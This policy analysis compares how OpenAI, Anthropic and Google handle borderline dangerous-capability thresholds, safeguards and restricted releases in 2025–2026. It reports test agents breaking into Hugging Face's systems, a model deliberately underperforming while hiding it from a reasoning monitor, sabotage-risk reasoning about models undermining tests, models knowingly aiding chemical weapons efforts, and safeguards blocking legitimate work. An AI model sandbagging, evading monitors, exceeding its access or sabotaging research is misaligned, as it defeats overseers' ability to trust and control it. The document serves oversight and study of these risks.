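OpenAI removed the Low and Medium ratings because they "were not operationally involved" in its work. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties the two remaining thresholds, High and Critical, to specific commitments. Safeguards no longer change a model's rating. Instead, OpenAI has to decide whether a High model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

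| Area | What High means | What High requires |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | The model meaningfully helps someone with basic technical training create a known threat | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before external release |
| Cybersecurity | The model automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws automatically | The same, plus safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use |
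| AI self-improvement | The model is worth as much as a capable mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher, compared with 2024 | Security controls |

(Misalignment here means a model acting harmfully without being asked to.) A Critical rating is much more demanding. In all three areas, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

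The revision also moved some of the thresholds and removed persuasion, the category that had given GPT-4o its Medium rating. To reach Critical in cybersecurity, a model previously had to find and exploit unknown flaws across all software projects. The threshold is now easier to reach because the model has to do so only in "many hardened real-world critical systems".

Critics disagreed about how much the change mattered. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary, accepts that the lower ratings could be seen as non-functional, but argues that they provided a useful scale for comparing models. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework isn't much of a commitment without a clearer standard for how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

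### Who decides, and what a rival can change

OpenAI starts with automated tests. For each test, it sets in advance a score that suggests a model may have reached a threshold. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results. It can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or it can take a middle option and ask for a "deep dive", such as expert testing or a laboratory study, which has no deadline.

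If the model has crossed a threshold, the group then assesses the safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or recommend stronger ones or different release conditions.

The final decision belongs to OpenAI's chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person can decide without the advisory group. A committee of the board oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision. These roles are much clearer than Google's unnamed "appropriate governance function", but OpenAI's leadership still appoints the members and chair of the group that advises it.

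OpenAI may also lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that lowering the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

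These conditions stop OpenAI from lowering its safeguards to the level of the least careful developer, but they allow it to go most of the way. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's stopped 60%, a cut to 65% would still leave OpenAI ahead. The framework also lets the Safety Advisory Group consider rivals' models in an ordinary review of safeguards, but the framework does not repeat the requirement to announce an adjustment there. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its August and September 2026 announcements about Astra.

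### How "treat as High" began

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and use software on a user's behalf. OpenAI treated the agent as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It did the same with GPT-5 in August. Because of this rating, OpenAI applied safeguards that included training to refuse dangerous requests, automated monitoring of conversations about biology, and bans for users who broke the rules.

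OpenAI extended the same approach to cybersecurity in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It had not found that the model crossed the High threshold, but it could not rule this out, so it applied the label. OpenAI later rated GPT-5.6 Sol High in both areas and added detectors that look for signs of cyber misuse in the model's internal activity.

| Release | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity | AI self-improvement |
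|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Treated as High | Below High | Below High |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Treated as High | Below High | Below High |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Treated as High | Treated as High | Below High |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | Treated as High | High | Below High |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Treated as High | Critical | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | High | Critical | High |

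### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Soon after the February release, a watchdog group called The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking a California law that requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. It argued that a High rating in cybersecurity requires safeguards against misalignment during large-scale internal use, and that OpenAI had not put them in place for GPT-5.3-Codex.

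OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said that its framework was ambiguously worded, and that it had meant the duty to apply only when a model combines High cyber ability with "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. Its indirect tests had not shown such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI did not argue in its defence that a precautionary High rating carries fewer duties than a proven one.

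The text of the framework favours The Midas Project. The list of safeguards for High cyber models includes the duty without any condition. The phrase "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appears beside it, in the description of the risk.

OpenAI's reading has some support elsewhere in the framework. An appendix lists several ways to show that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm, including evidence that it can't carry out tasks autonomously. OpenAI could therefore have used its autonomy tests to meet the duty. But it would have had to make that case in a safeguards report for the Safety Advisory Group to assess, which is more demanding than deciding that no case was needed.

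There seems to have been no public ruling on the complaint. OpenAI's later wording is close to its original defence. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the framework requires safeguards for internal use of Astra because of its cyber capabilities "and ability to act autonomously". The same argument could therefore come up again with a model that is High in cybersecurity but less autonomous.

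During a cybersecurity test in the summer of 2026, agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, judging by later tests, the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the breach. At the time, OpenAI did not monitor every internal training and test run in which a model could use tools. The breach doesn't settle the complaint, which concerned another model, but it shows why safeguards for internal use matter, since a model can do damage outside the company before anyone considers releasing it.

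### Biology: a precaution more than a year old

The card for GPT-6 Astra shows unusually clearly the basis for "treat as High". OpenAI used four tests of whether a model could help a novice with laboratory work. Because Astra refused many questions, OpenAI also calculated an adjusted score that counts every refusal as correct.

| Test | Sign of High | Astra's score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
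| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Fixing errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Fixing errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

On the adjusted scores, Astra passed three of the four marks. It reached the 80% mark on the 60-question tacit knowledge test only because of the adjustment. Astra got 38 questions right, and the adjustment also counted the 16 it didn't answer as correct. That is generous, but Astra was right on 38 of the 44 questions it did answer, or 86%, so it would probably have passed if it had answered all 60.

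A bigger difficulty is that OpenAI thinks the tacit knowledge test and the test on unpublished protocols may be so easy that they can't distinguish between current models. It is considering retiring both, and the two tests that would remain give conflicting results.

OpenAI concluded that, as a precaution, it should treat Astra as High, and added that laboratory studies with human participants might change this. But it describes the decision inconsistently. In one part of the card, OpenAI writes that it "determined" that Astra reaches High in biology and chemistry. In another, it writes that it is "treating" Astra as High, and a few paragraphs later that it is doing so "precautionarily". More than a year after OpenAI first used the precautionary label, a reader can't tell whether it thinks the model has crossed the threshold.

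OpenAI does not always assign the higher rating as a precaution. Astra also took four tests for the Critical rating in biology, which concerns expert-level threats, and fell short on all of them. It came closest on predicting which variants of a harmless virus would assemble properly, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. On a test of how well coronaviruses enter cells, its best score was 0.45 against a threshold of 0.75. OpenAI calls these thresholds preliminary, and it set those for three of the tests partly by surveying 14 outside experts. It concluded that Astra was not Critical and kept the High safeguards.

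SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested OpenAI's next flagship model before release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes in biological ability and no distinct jump. SecureBio also found that, unlike earlier models, an early version with some safeguards switched off rarely refused requests about evading screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused them all. The full set of safeguards had blocked these requests throughout, so the fix restored a second layer of protection.

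### Cybersecurity: from "cannot rule out" to Critical

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyber capabilities. On 1 September it found that Astra met the threshold, and two days later it released the model with tighter limits on who could use its most advanced cyber abilities.

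The best evidence came from tests in which OpenAI's experts supervised Astra but could not give it ideas. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and took 29 hours to build a working attack. The experts then realised that the version tested lacked some of the browser's normal protections, and Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also took control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

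Outside results were less clear. Irregular, a security company, gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's definition of Critical also refers to "many" hardened systems, but the company's supervised tests covered only a few. OpenAI accepted strong but incomplete evidence as enough, though it could have cited these gaps to keep Astra at High for longer.

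It is harder to say whether OpenAI did everything that the Critical level requires. In April 2025 the company expected to update its framework before any model reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that on 18 August OpenAI was still rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023. OpenAI's September documents on Astra still used the 2025 definition of Critical.

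If a model is Critical, the 2025 text requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. After the "cannot rule out" verdict, OpenAI instead stopped only the Astra work that did not meet its new security requirements. It had also held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, and restarted that run on 28 August. OpenAI could argue that by then it had specified the safeguards. But the framework does not specify what a developer must stop when it only suspects that a model is Critical.

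The safeguards were substantial. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitoring of Astra whenever it uses tools. This monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

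OpenAI strengthened refusals as well as monitoring for the released model. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What rounding up gains and hides

Treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High looks like a good decision in hindsight. OpenAI reports that it strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch after February, and by September it had a Critical model. A Medium rating in February would not have required this work, so if OpenAI had waited for proof that a model was High, it would have had less time to build and test the safeguards.

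A precautionary High rating also has drawbacks. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and tasks unrelated to security. If a model is below the threshold, its users face these disruptions for little benefit. And once a company has applied the safeguards, it has less reason to fund the laboratory study that would show whether the model needs them.

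The label also hides progress. In biology, every model in the table above has been rated High or treated as High, so the rating can't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra is barely over the threshold or far beyond it. The old scale would not have helped much, because it had only one level between Low and High.

A better remedy would be to report the evidence and the response separately. For GPT-6 Astra in biology, the entry could read "threshold: not established; safeguards: all those required for High; next evidence: laboratory study, with a date". This would also have narrowed the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, because OpenAI would have had to list each duty it accepted and give its reasons for any duty it did not accept.

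### AI self-improvement, where rounding up is harder

OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra below the High threshold for AI self-improvement and did not add a precautionary label. The model found and fixed 32 of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days. It also beat GPT-5.6 Sol at speeding up the training of a small language model. But its debugging score was below the mark for High.

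Less than eleven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and rated it High, while the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol stayed below that threshold (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier*, 2026). The September model may already have been close to High, or Astra may have been a large step up. The framework commits OpenAI to start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, but it has no published alert level from which outsiders could have learned how close Astra was to High.

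A capability test is also reliable only if the model is trying. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so, a monitor reading its written reasoning detected less than 11% of the deliberate failures, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so the result isn't evidence that it underperformed on the self-improvement tests. But OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that deliberately underperformed, which is a reason to be cautious about any score just below a threshold.

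Rating Astra High in September would have required little more of OpenAI under its own rules. The only listed requirement is a set of security controls, which the model already needed because of its ratings in biology and cybersecurity.

Misuse safeguards mostly restrict what customers can do, whereas a halt to development at the Critical level would stop OpenAI's own research. The company would therefore have much more to lose by rating a model Critical on uncertain evidence than by rating one High, so it would have much more reason to wait for proof.

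However, waiting would be dangerous. One of the two definitions of Critical self-improvement is progress at five times the 2024 rate, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI's example is developing a new model generation in four weeks. If "several months" means three, OpenAI could build about three new generations before it had the evidence that would require it to stop. The other definition, a research agent better than any human scientist, should give an earlier signal, but only if OpenAI is willing to act on a borderline result.

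## Anthropic: when a capability cannot be ruled out

Anthropic had a written rule for treating a borderline model as dangerous before OpenAI began doing so in July 2025. It applied the rule to biological weapons in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. By February 2026, Anthropic also found it hard to rule out that its models could automate AI research. This time it concluded the model was below the threshold, and two weeks later it replaced the rule.

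### The rule in version 2

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) pairs each capability threshold with a level of safeguards. AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) was the standard for all of Anthropic's models at the time. ASL-3 adds stronger defences against misuse and against theft of a model's weights by groups such as criminal gangs.

Anthropic first checked whether a new model was notably more capable than the last one it had fully tested. If so, it identified the most likely routes to harm and tested the model without its safety training. It also tried to bring out the model's abilities the way a realistic attacker would, and forecast how much the results might improve before the next full assessment.

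Anthropic then had to show that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold. If it could not, it had to treat the model as having crossed the threshold, apply ASL-3 and check that the model did not need ASL-4. In a footnote, Anthropic anticipated a long period in which it could neither demonstrate that models were close to a threshold nor rule out the risk.

Under Anthropic's rule, an inconclusive result led directly to stronger safeguards, whereas AgentAssay's rule sends it to a reviewer. If those safeguards were not ready, Anthropic could use quicker measures that gave the same assurance. Otherwise, it had to withdraw the model or, if the problem was security, delete the weights.

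The rule did not specify how far below the threshold a model had to be. The first version of the policy, from 2023, had required a safety buffer of six times the "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish that buffer. It dropped the figure because it did not think the science of testing was mature enough to support one. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, therefore had to judge whether the evidence was sufficient.

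### Claude Opus 4: safeguards without a finding

The threshold for Opus 4 was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that Opus 4 clearly outperformed the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some related tests, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Some outside testers also found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4 improved less and did not approach the threshold.

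Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 safeguards, so it applied them while it continued to study the question. It had not determined that they were necessary, and it left open a return to ASL-2.

The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, language models that check requests and answers in real time and block dangerous ones. They targeted "universal jailbreaks", ways of phrasing requests that reliably get past a model's protections. Anthropic also paid outsiders to report such jailbreaks and let vetted organisations apply for exemptions. To protect the model's weights, it limited how much data could leave its systems and required two people to authorise certain actions. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

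The uncertain test results for Opus 4 did change what Anthropic released, in large part because of an earlier decision. After launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic had decided to put the stronger protections on its next most advanced model whether or not it had found them necessary, so that it would have them ready before it needed them and could learn from using them. The company could therefore respond to the results by switching on safeguards it had already built.

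The safeguards did not always work. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, Anthropic later disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed at the time. The company raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though only to "low".

### Did Anthropic narrow its promises before the launch?

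Anthropic changed the policy twice in the two months before Opus 4. Critics can fairly ask whether it was making its commitments easier to meet as the deadline approached.

In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had developed models at the level below. It promised instead to review all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. In the changelog to version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company explains that dangerous abilities do not develop in distinct levels. The March 2025 version also added a higher threshold for weapons, so Anthropic was still planning for more dangerous models, but it had not yet specified the ASL-4 safeguards.

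The second change came on 14 May 2025, the same month as the launch. ASL-3 had covered theft by most employees and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state.

Anthropic argues that the danger at this threshold comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that a universal jailbreak is more likely than theft to cause this. It also thinks few employees could steal a model. But a single employee who stole and published the weights would also give large numbers of people an unprotected model, and Anthropic could not withdraw it. The company's argument is a good reason to put jailbreaks first but a weaker one to exclude insiders. Anthropic also made the change so close to the launch that it looked like a concession to the schedule.

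### The AI research threshold

Under version 2.1, a model reached the first AI research threshold, "AI R&D-4", if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. Such a model required ASL-3 security and a written case that identified the main risks from misaligned models and explained how Anthropic had reduced them to an acceptable level. A model reached the next threshold, "AI R&D-5", if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress. That model required at least ASL-4 security, which had to stop states from stealing the weights.

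At first, Anthropic could rule out both thresholds by showing that a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Once a model can do those tasks, the company has to determine whether the model could replace a researcher, which is much harder.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on assessments more subjective than it would like. It had made the same point in the cards for Opus 4.5 and 4.6. When it launched Opus 4.5, Anthropic had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable.

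Anthropic's conclusion may well have been right. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, judged that even the later Claude Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. But METR tested the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. The version 2 rule was written for this situation, in which testers think a model is probably below a threshold but cannot show it.

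Treating Opus 4.6 as having crossed AI R&D-4 would not have required much more work, because Anthropic had adopted ASL-3 security with Opus 4 and the sabotage report covered much of what the written case required. The follow-up check would have been harder. Anthropic would have had to show that the model was also sufficiently far below AI R&D-5, and if it could not, it would have needed security that could stop attacks by a state.

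### What the sabotage report found

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 considers whether the model might itself take actions that make a later catastrophe more likely, for example by tampering with research inside an AI company. Its argument rests on several claims. One is that experience with earlier models and Anthropic's training methods give little reason to expect dangerous goals. Another is that tests found no coherent dangerous goals, only limited misbehaviour in particular contexts. A third is that Opus 4.6 could not have undermined those tests, partly because it was not reliable enough on complex tasks.

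The third claim will become harder to support as models improve. A model that could replace a researcher would probably also be better at recognising and manipulating a test, so the argument for safety depends partly on the ability that Anthropic found hard to rule out.

According to SOFX's *Anthropic Safety Report Finds AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing* (2026), Anthropic rated the overall catastrophic risk as very low in its 53-page report. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) notes that Anthropic did not consider the risk negligible. In new tests of models using a computer, Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were more open to misuse than expected in some settings, and knowingly helped, in small ways, with efforts to develop chemical weapons.

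Outsiders could examine the argument in the report, and METR (2026) reviewed both the original and a revised version. But Anthropic published the report after the system card and after finding that the model was below the threshold. The middle verdict led to more disclosure, but there is no sign that it changed the model or who could use it.

### Version 3 separates plans from recommendations

Two weeks later, on 24 February, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry recommendations on its own.

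The company's main reason is competition. If a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose influence and the ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also found that fixed lists of safeguards for future models were too rigid.

Two new kinds of document support the policy. In a risk report, due every three to six months, Anthropic assesses the danger from all of its public models and some internal ones, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify that danger. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals for improving safeguards, which Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as firm commitments.

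Some roadmap goals are easier to meet than others. In April 2026 Anthropic counted one goal as achieved because it had launched a set of ambitious security research projects, which is far short of having the security in place. For another goal, which had a better test, Anthropic built an automated system to attack its biological weapons classifiers and compared it with the best human attempts on 24 combinations of question and classifier. The system did better on 23 and tied on the other, and it took one or two days, while the human contests had taken weeks or months.

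Critics read the new policy as replacing a binding trigger with a judgment, and the wording supports them. Version 2 required Anthropic to act if it could not show that a model was below a threshold. Under version 3, Anthropic discusses in its risk reports whether it believes a model has crossed one, so an uncertain result no longer automatically leads to stronger safeguards.

The old rule was less automatic than it looked, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the company had shown enough. They still make the final decision in most cases. The new policy's recommendations on misaligned AI apply earlier than the old policy did, starting as soon as it is plausible that a model could carry out serious sabotage, even if it could not replace a researcher.

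### A threshold that moved three times

Version 3 also changed the thresholds. The table shows the main changes to the one for AI research.

| Version | What counts as crossing the AI research threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025 | The model can do all the work of an entry-level researcher (a higher threshold covers dramatic acceleration) |
| 3.0, February 2026 | The model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
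| 3.1, April 2026 | Models can replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI's help |
| 3.4, July 2026 | As in 3.1, but progress must also be twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed significantly |

In February, Anthropic removed the lower threshold, which it had found hard to rule out for Opus 4.6. Version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) clarified that "double" refers to progress in AI, not researchers' productivity. If better algorithms and more computing power normally produce a ninefold improvement in a year, doubling the rate would produce two years' improvement in one year, an 81-fold gain.

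The July change made the threshold harder to reach. Suppose progress without AI's help would now be 10 points a year on some scale, the fastest sustained rate in the past was 14, and the actual rate is 21. The actual rate is more than twice the rate without AI, so it would meet the April test if automation was a plausible cause. The July test would require at least 28, twice the fastest sustained rate in the past.

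Anthropic says it wants to detect when AI progress starts to accelerate itself. If AI is only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, overall progress may stay steady, and there is less reason to expect runaway acceleration. This reasoning is sensible for that particular danger, but it also means that AI could be doing a very large share of the research without crossing the threshold.

In May, Anthropic changed its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, raising the capability required and lowering the damage required. The February threshold covered a model that could "significantly help" a moderately resourced team with expert support to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since May, the model has had to substitute for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, but the damage has only had to be comparable to that of COVID-19.

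In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August 2026 report, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic sometimes concedes points like his but does not change its conclusions.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In August 2026, Anthropic published its second risk report. Webull reports that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic added to its products and internal systems. The company believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not twice as fast. It rated the risk from automated research as low.

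SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic was "less confident in this assessment" than before. Its best task-based tests were becoming less useful because the models did so well on them. The company also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". As recently as July, it had rated this risk as very low for Claude Fable 5, then its most capable model for general use.

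Anthropic was less certain in the private version of its report than in the public one. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it considered it plausible that the true figure was higher, though it thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated from one of the company's indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

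In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

METR then made its own estimate of the speed-up in an eleven-week study. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main estimate, that Anthropic's scores on a scale combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

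An estimate of 1.9 with a range of 1.5 to 2.8 is a borderline result in the strict sense, because the cut-off of 2 lies well inside the range. Under the version 2 rule, Anthropic could hardly have shown that it was sufficiently far below such a cut-off, but under version 3.4 it can conclude from the same evidence that it has not crossed the threshold.

A reasonable argument supports that conclusion. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, progress without AI would have been about 1.18 times the earlier rate, and AI would have multiplied that by only about 1.6. But AI may already have been speeding up research in the earlier period, in which case comparing today's progress with that period would understate AI's effect.

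### Claude Fable 5.2

Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic told investors in an early November 2026 securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its study, thinks Anthropic had already crossed it.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, four days after METR published its estimate. As with version 5.1, a Mythos form of the model is also available, but only to vetted organisations, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In the system card, Anthropic again placed the model below the AI research threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the card, Mowshowitz (2026) rejects that finding but tentatively accepts that the risk from misalignment is still low.

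He also agrees with Anthropic that the model is below the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. In a trial described in the card, experts used the model on demanding scientific tasks, and 27 of the 32 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

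Mowshowitz's main complaint about the biological tests is that Anthropic has not explained what result would have crossed the threshold. He calls the company's risk assessments "a function of vibes", although he thinks they usually lead to good decisions. A stated cut-off would at least let readers see how close each model came. Without one, a series of modest improvements could take a model past the danger point without any single result standing out.

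### Why the two borderline cases ended differently

| | Biological weapons, Opus 4 | AI research, Opus 4.6 and later |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's finding | Could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold | Not crossed, with falling confidence |
| Next safeguards | Already built | Security against states still at the research stage |
| Who would bear most of the cost | Users whose requests the classifiers wrongly block | Anthropic, if it had to slow or stop its own research |
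| What followed | Stronger safeguards on the released model | Sabotage reports, then risk reports |

The evidence explains part of the difference. Opus 4 made a clear jump on the relevant tests, whereas nobody had shown that Opus 4.6 could replace a researcher. That explanation has weakened since METR's estimate came so close to a doubling.

The other differences probably mattered too. In May 2025, a cautious answer meant turning on classifiers that would inconvenience a small share of users. For AI research, a cautious answer could have required security that Anthropic did not know how to provide, so it would have had to stop or break the rule. OpenAI has a similar incentive to wait for proof before it rates a model Critical for AI self-improvement.

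Version 3.4 does attach some consequences to crossing the AI research threshold, such as outside review of heavily redacted risk reports. It also requires Anthropic to delay development, but only in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model. It must then wait until it has a strong safety argument. Such a lead would probably be hard to show in a month when OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement. The second situation is when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a similar model or is close to having one can make a strong safety argument. It must then wait until it at least matches their efforts to reduce risk.

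A rule that treats a model as dangerous when its capabilities are uncertain therefore works best if the developer has already built the next safeguards, or at least a useful part of them. Anthropic accepts in version 3.4 that it may be sensible to add AI research thresholds that come earlier or are easier to measure, with less demanding safeguards, but it had not added any as of that version.

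## Restricted release and outside checks on borderline decisions

A developer whose safeguards are not ready for public release can release a model to a few organisations it has checked, or keep it for its own staff. In 2026, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all limited who could use their models' strongest cyber abilities. Such limits change what reaches users, at least temporarily, but they may only delay a full release. That depends on what the developer must show before it gives more people access, and on whether anyone else can block wider access.

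### Who gets access, and on what terms

In *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, Flynn (2026) announced Google's Fairwind Program, which launched on 2 September with more than 650 partners. The program gave priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure such as hospitals and power networks, and companies whose software many others rely on. It aimed to give them time to fix weaknesses before attackers could use similar tools.

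Under Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, Google checks each applicant's security history and record of ethical conduct. A partner may give access only to its own cybersecurity, incident response or penetration testing teams. It must track how employees use the model, and it can't share or resell access. Within those limits, the teams may do work that would look suspicious from an ordinary user, such as simulating an authorised attack or analysing malware.

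The vetting partly replaces the filters. Anthropic described the same idea in 2024, when it planned to judge potential partners on their trustworthiness and the benefits of their planned work, and said it could adjust the usual safeguards for those that passed. This makes sense because security teams often need help with requests that a filter blocks.

A background check happens before a partner's first request, while a filter checks every request. As a hypothetical example, suppose 650 partners each give 20 employees access, and one account in 1,000 is stolen or misused in a year. That would be 13 of the 13,000 accounts. The rules on logins and tracking therefore matter as much as the background check.

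OpenAI also has a trusted access programme for cyberdefence. In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI argues for "controlled acceleration", which means giving trusted defenders advanced abilities quickly while keeping safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI planned to offer thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams a version of GPT-5.4 for security work that refused fewer legitimate requests. In biology, OpenAI introduced a special access programme with GPT-5 in August 2025, which offered a less restricted model to vetted customers in fields such as biodefence.

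According to SecurityBuzz's *Frontier AI Just Got a Kill Switch for Hackers*, Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a security partnership that includes Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, first gave access to about 50 organisations and later added 150. A small group is easier to supervise, but it leaves out many hospitals, schools and small firms that attackers also target.

### How long the restrictions lasted

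| Model | Restricted access | General access | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Fairwind partners, 30 September 2026 | The same model with cyber guardrails, 13 October | 13 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Glasswing partners, April 2026 | Claude Fable 5, a later model with extra safeguards, June | About two months |
| GPT-6 Astra | Vetted users of its most advanced cyber abilities, 3 September 2026 | The model with those abilities limited, 3 September | None |

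Google stated some conditions for widening access to Argon. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) reports that Google would widen access after more testing, starting with paying subscribers. *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026) adds that Google was strengthening its safeguards against cyber and CBRN misuse and still adjusting its guardrails with feedback from early testers. These conditions describe work to be done but not a result that Argon had to reach. An outsider could not have used them to tell whether the wider release would come in two weeks or six months.

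The release came in 13 days, and Google published safety evidence with it. Kavukcuoglu's release post, *Gemini 4 Argon*, is dated 13 October, and *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026) summarises its safety figures. Outside testers who attacked the biological safeguards got useful help with less than 1% of the sub-tasks they tried. Attacks that hide instructions in material the model reads succeeded 0.7% of the time. Google's longer safety report also covers independent testing for CBRN and cyber risks.

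This is much better than widening access without explanation. But to show that the 13 days made a difference, Google would also need figures for the guardrails as they stood on 30 September. Without those figures, readers can't rule out that the same guardrails would have passed on the first day.

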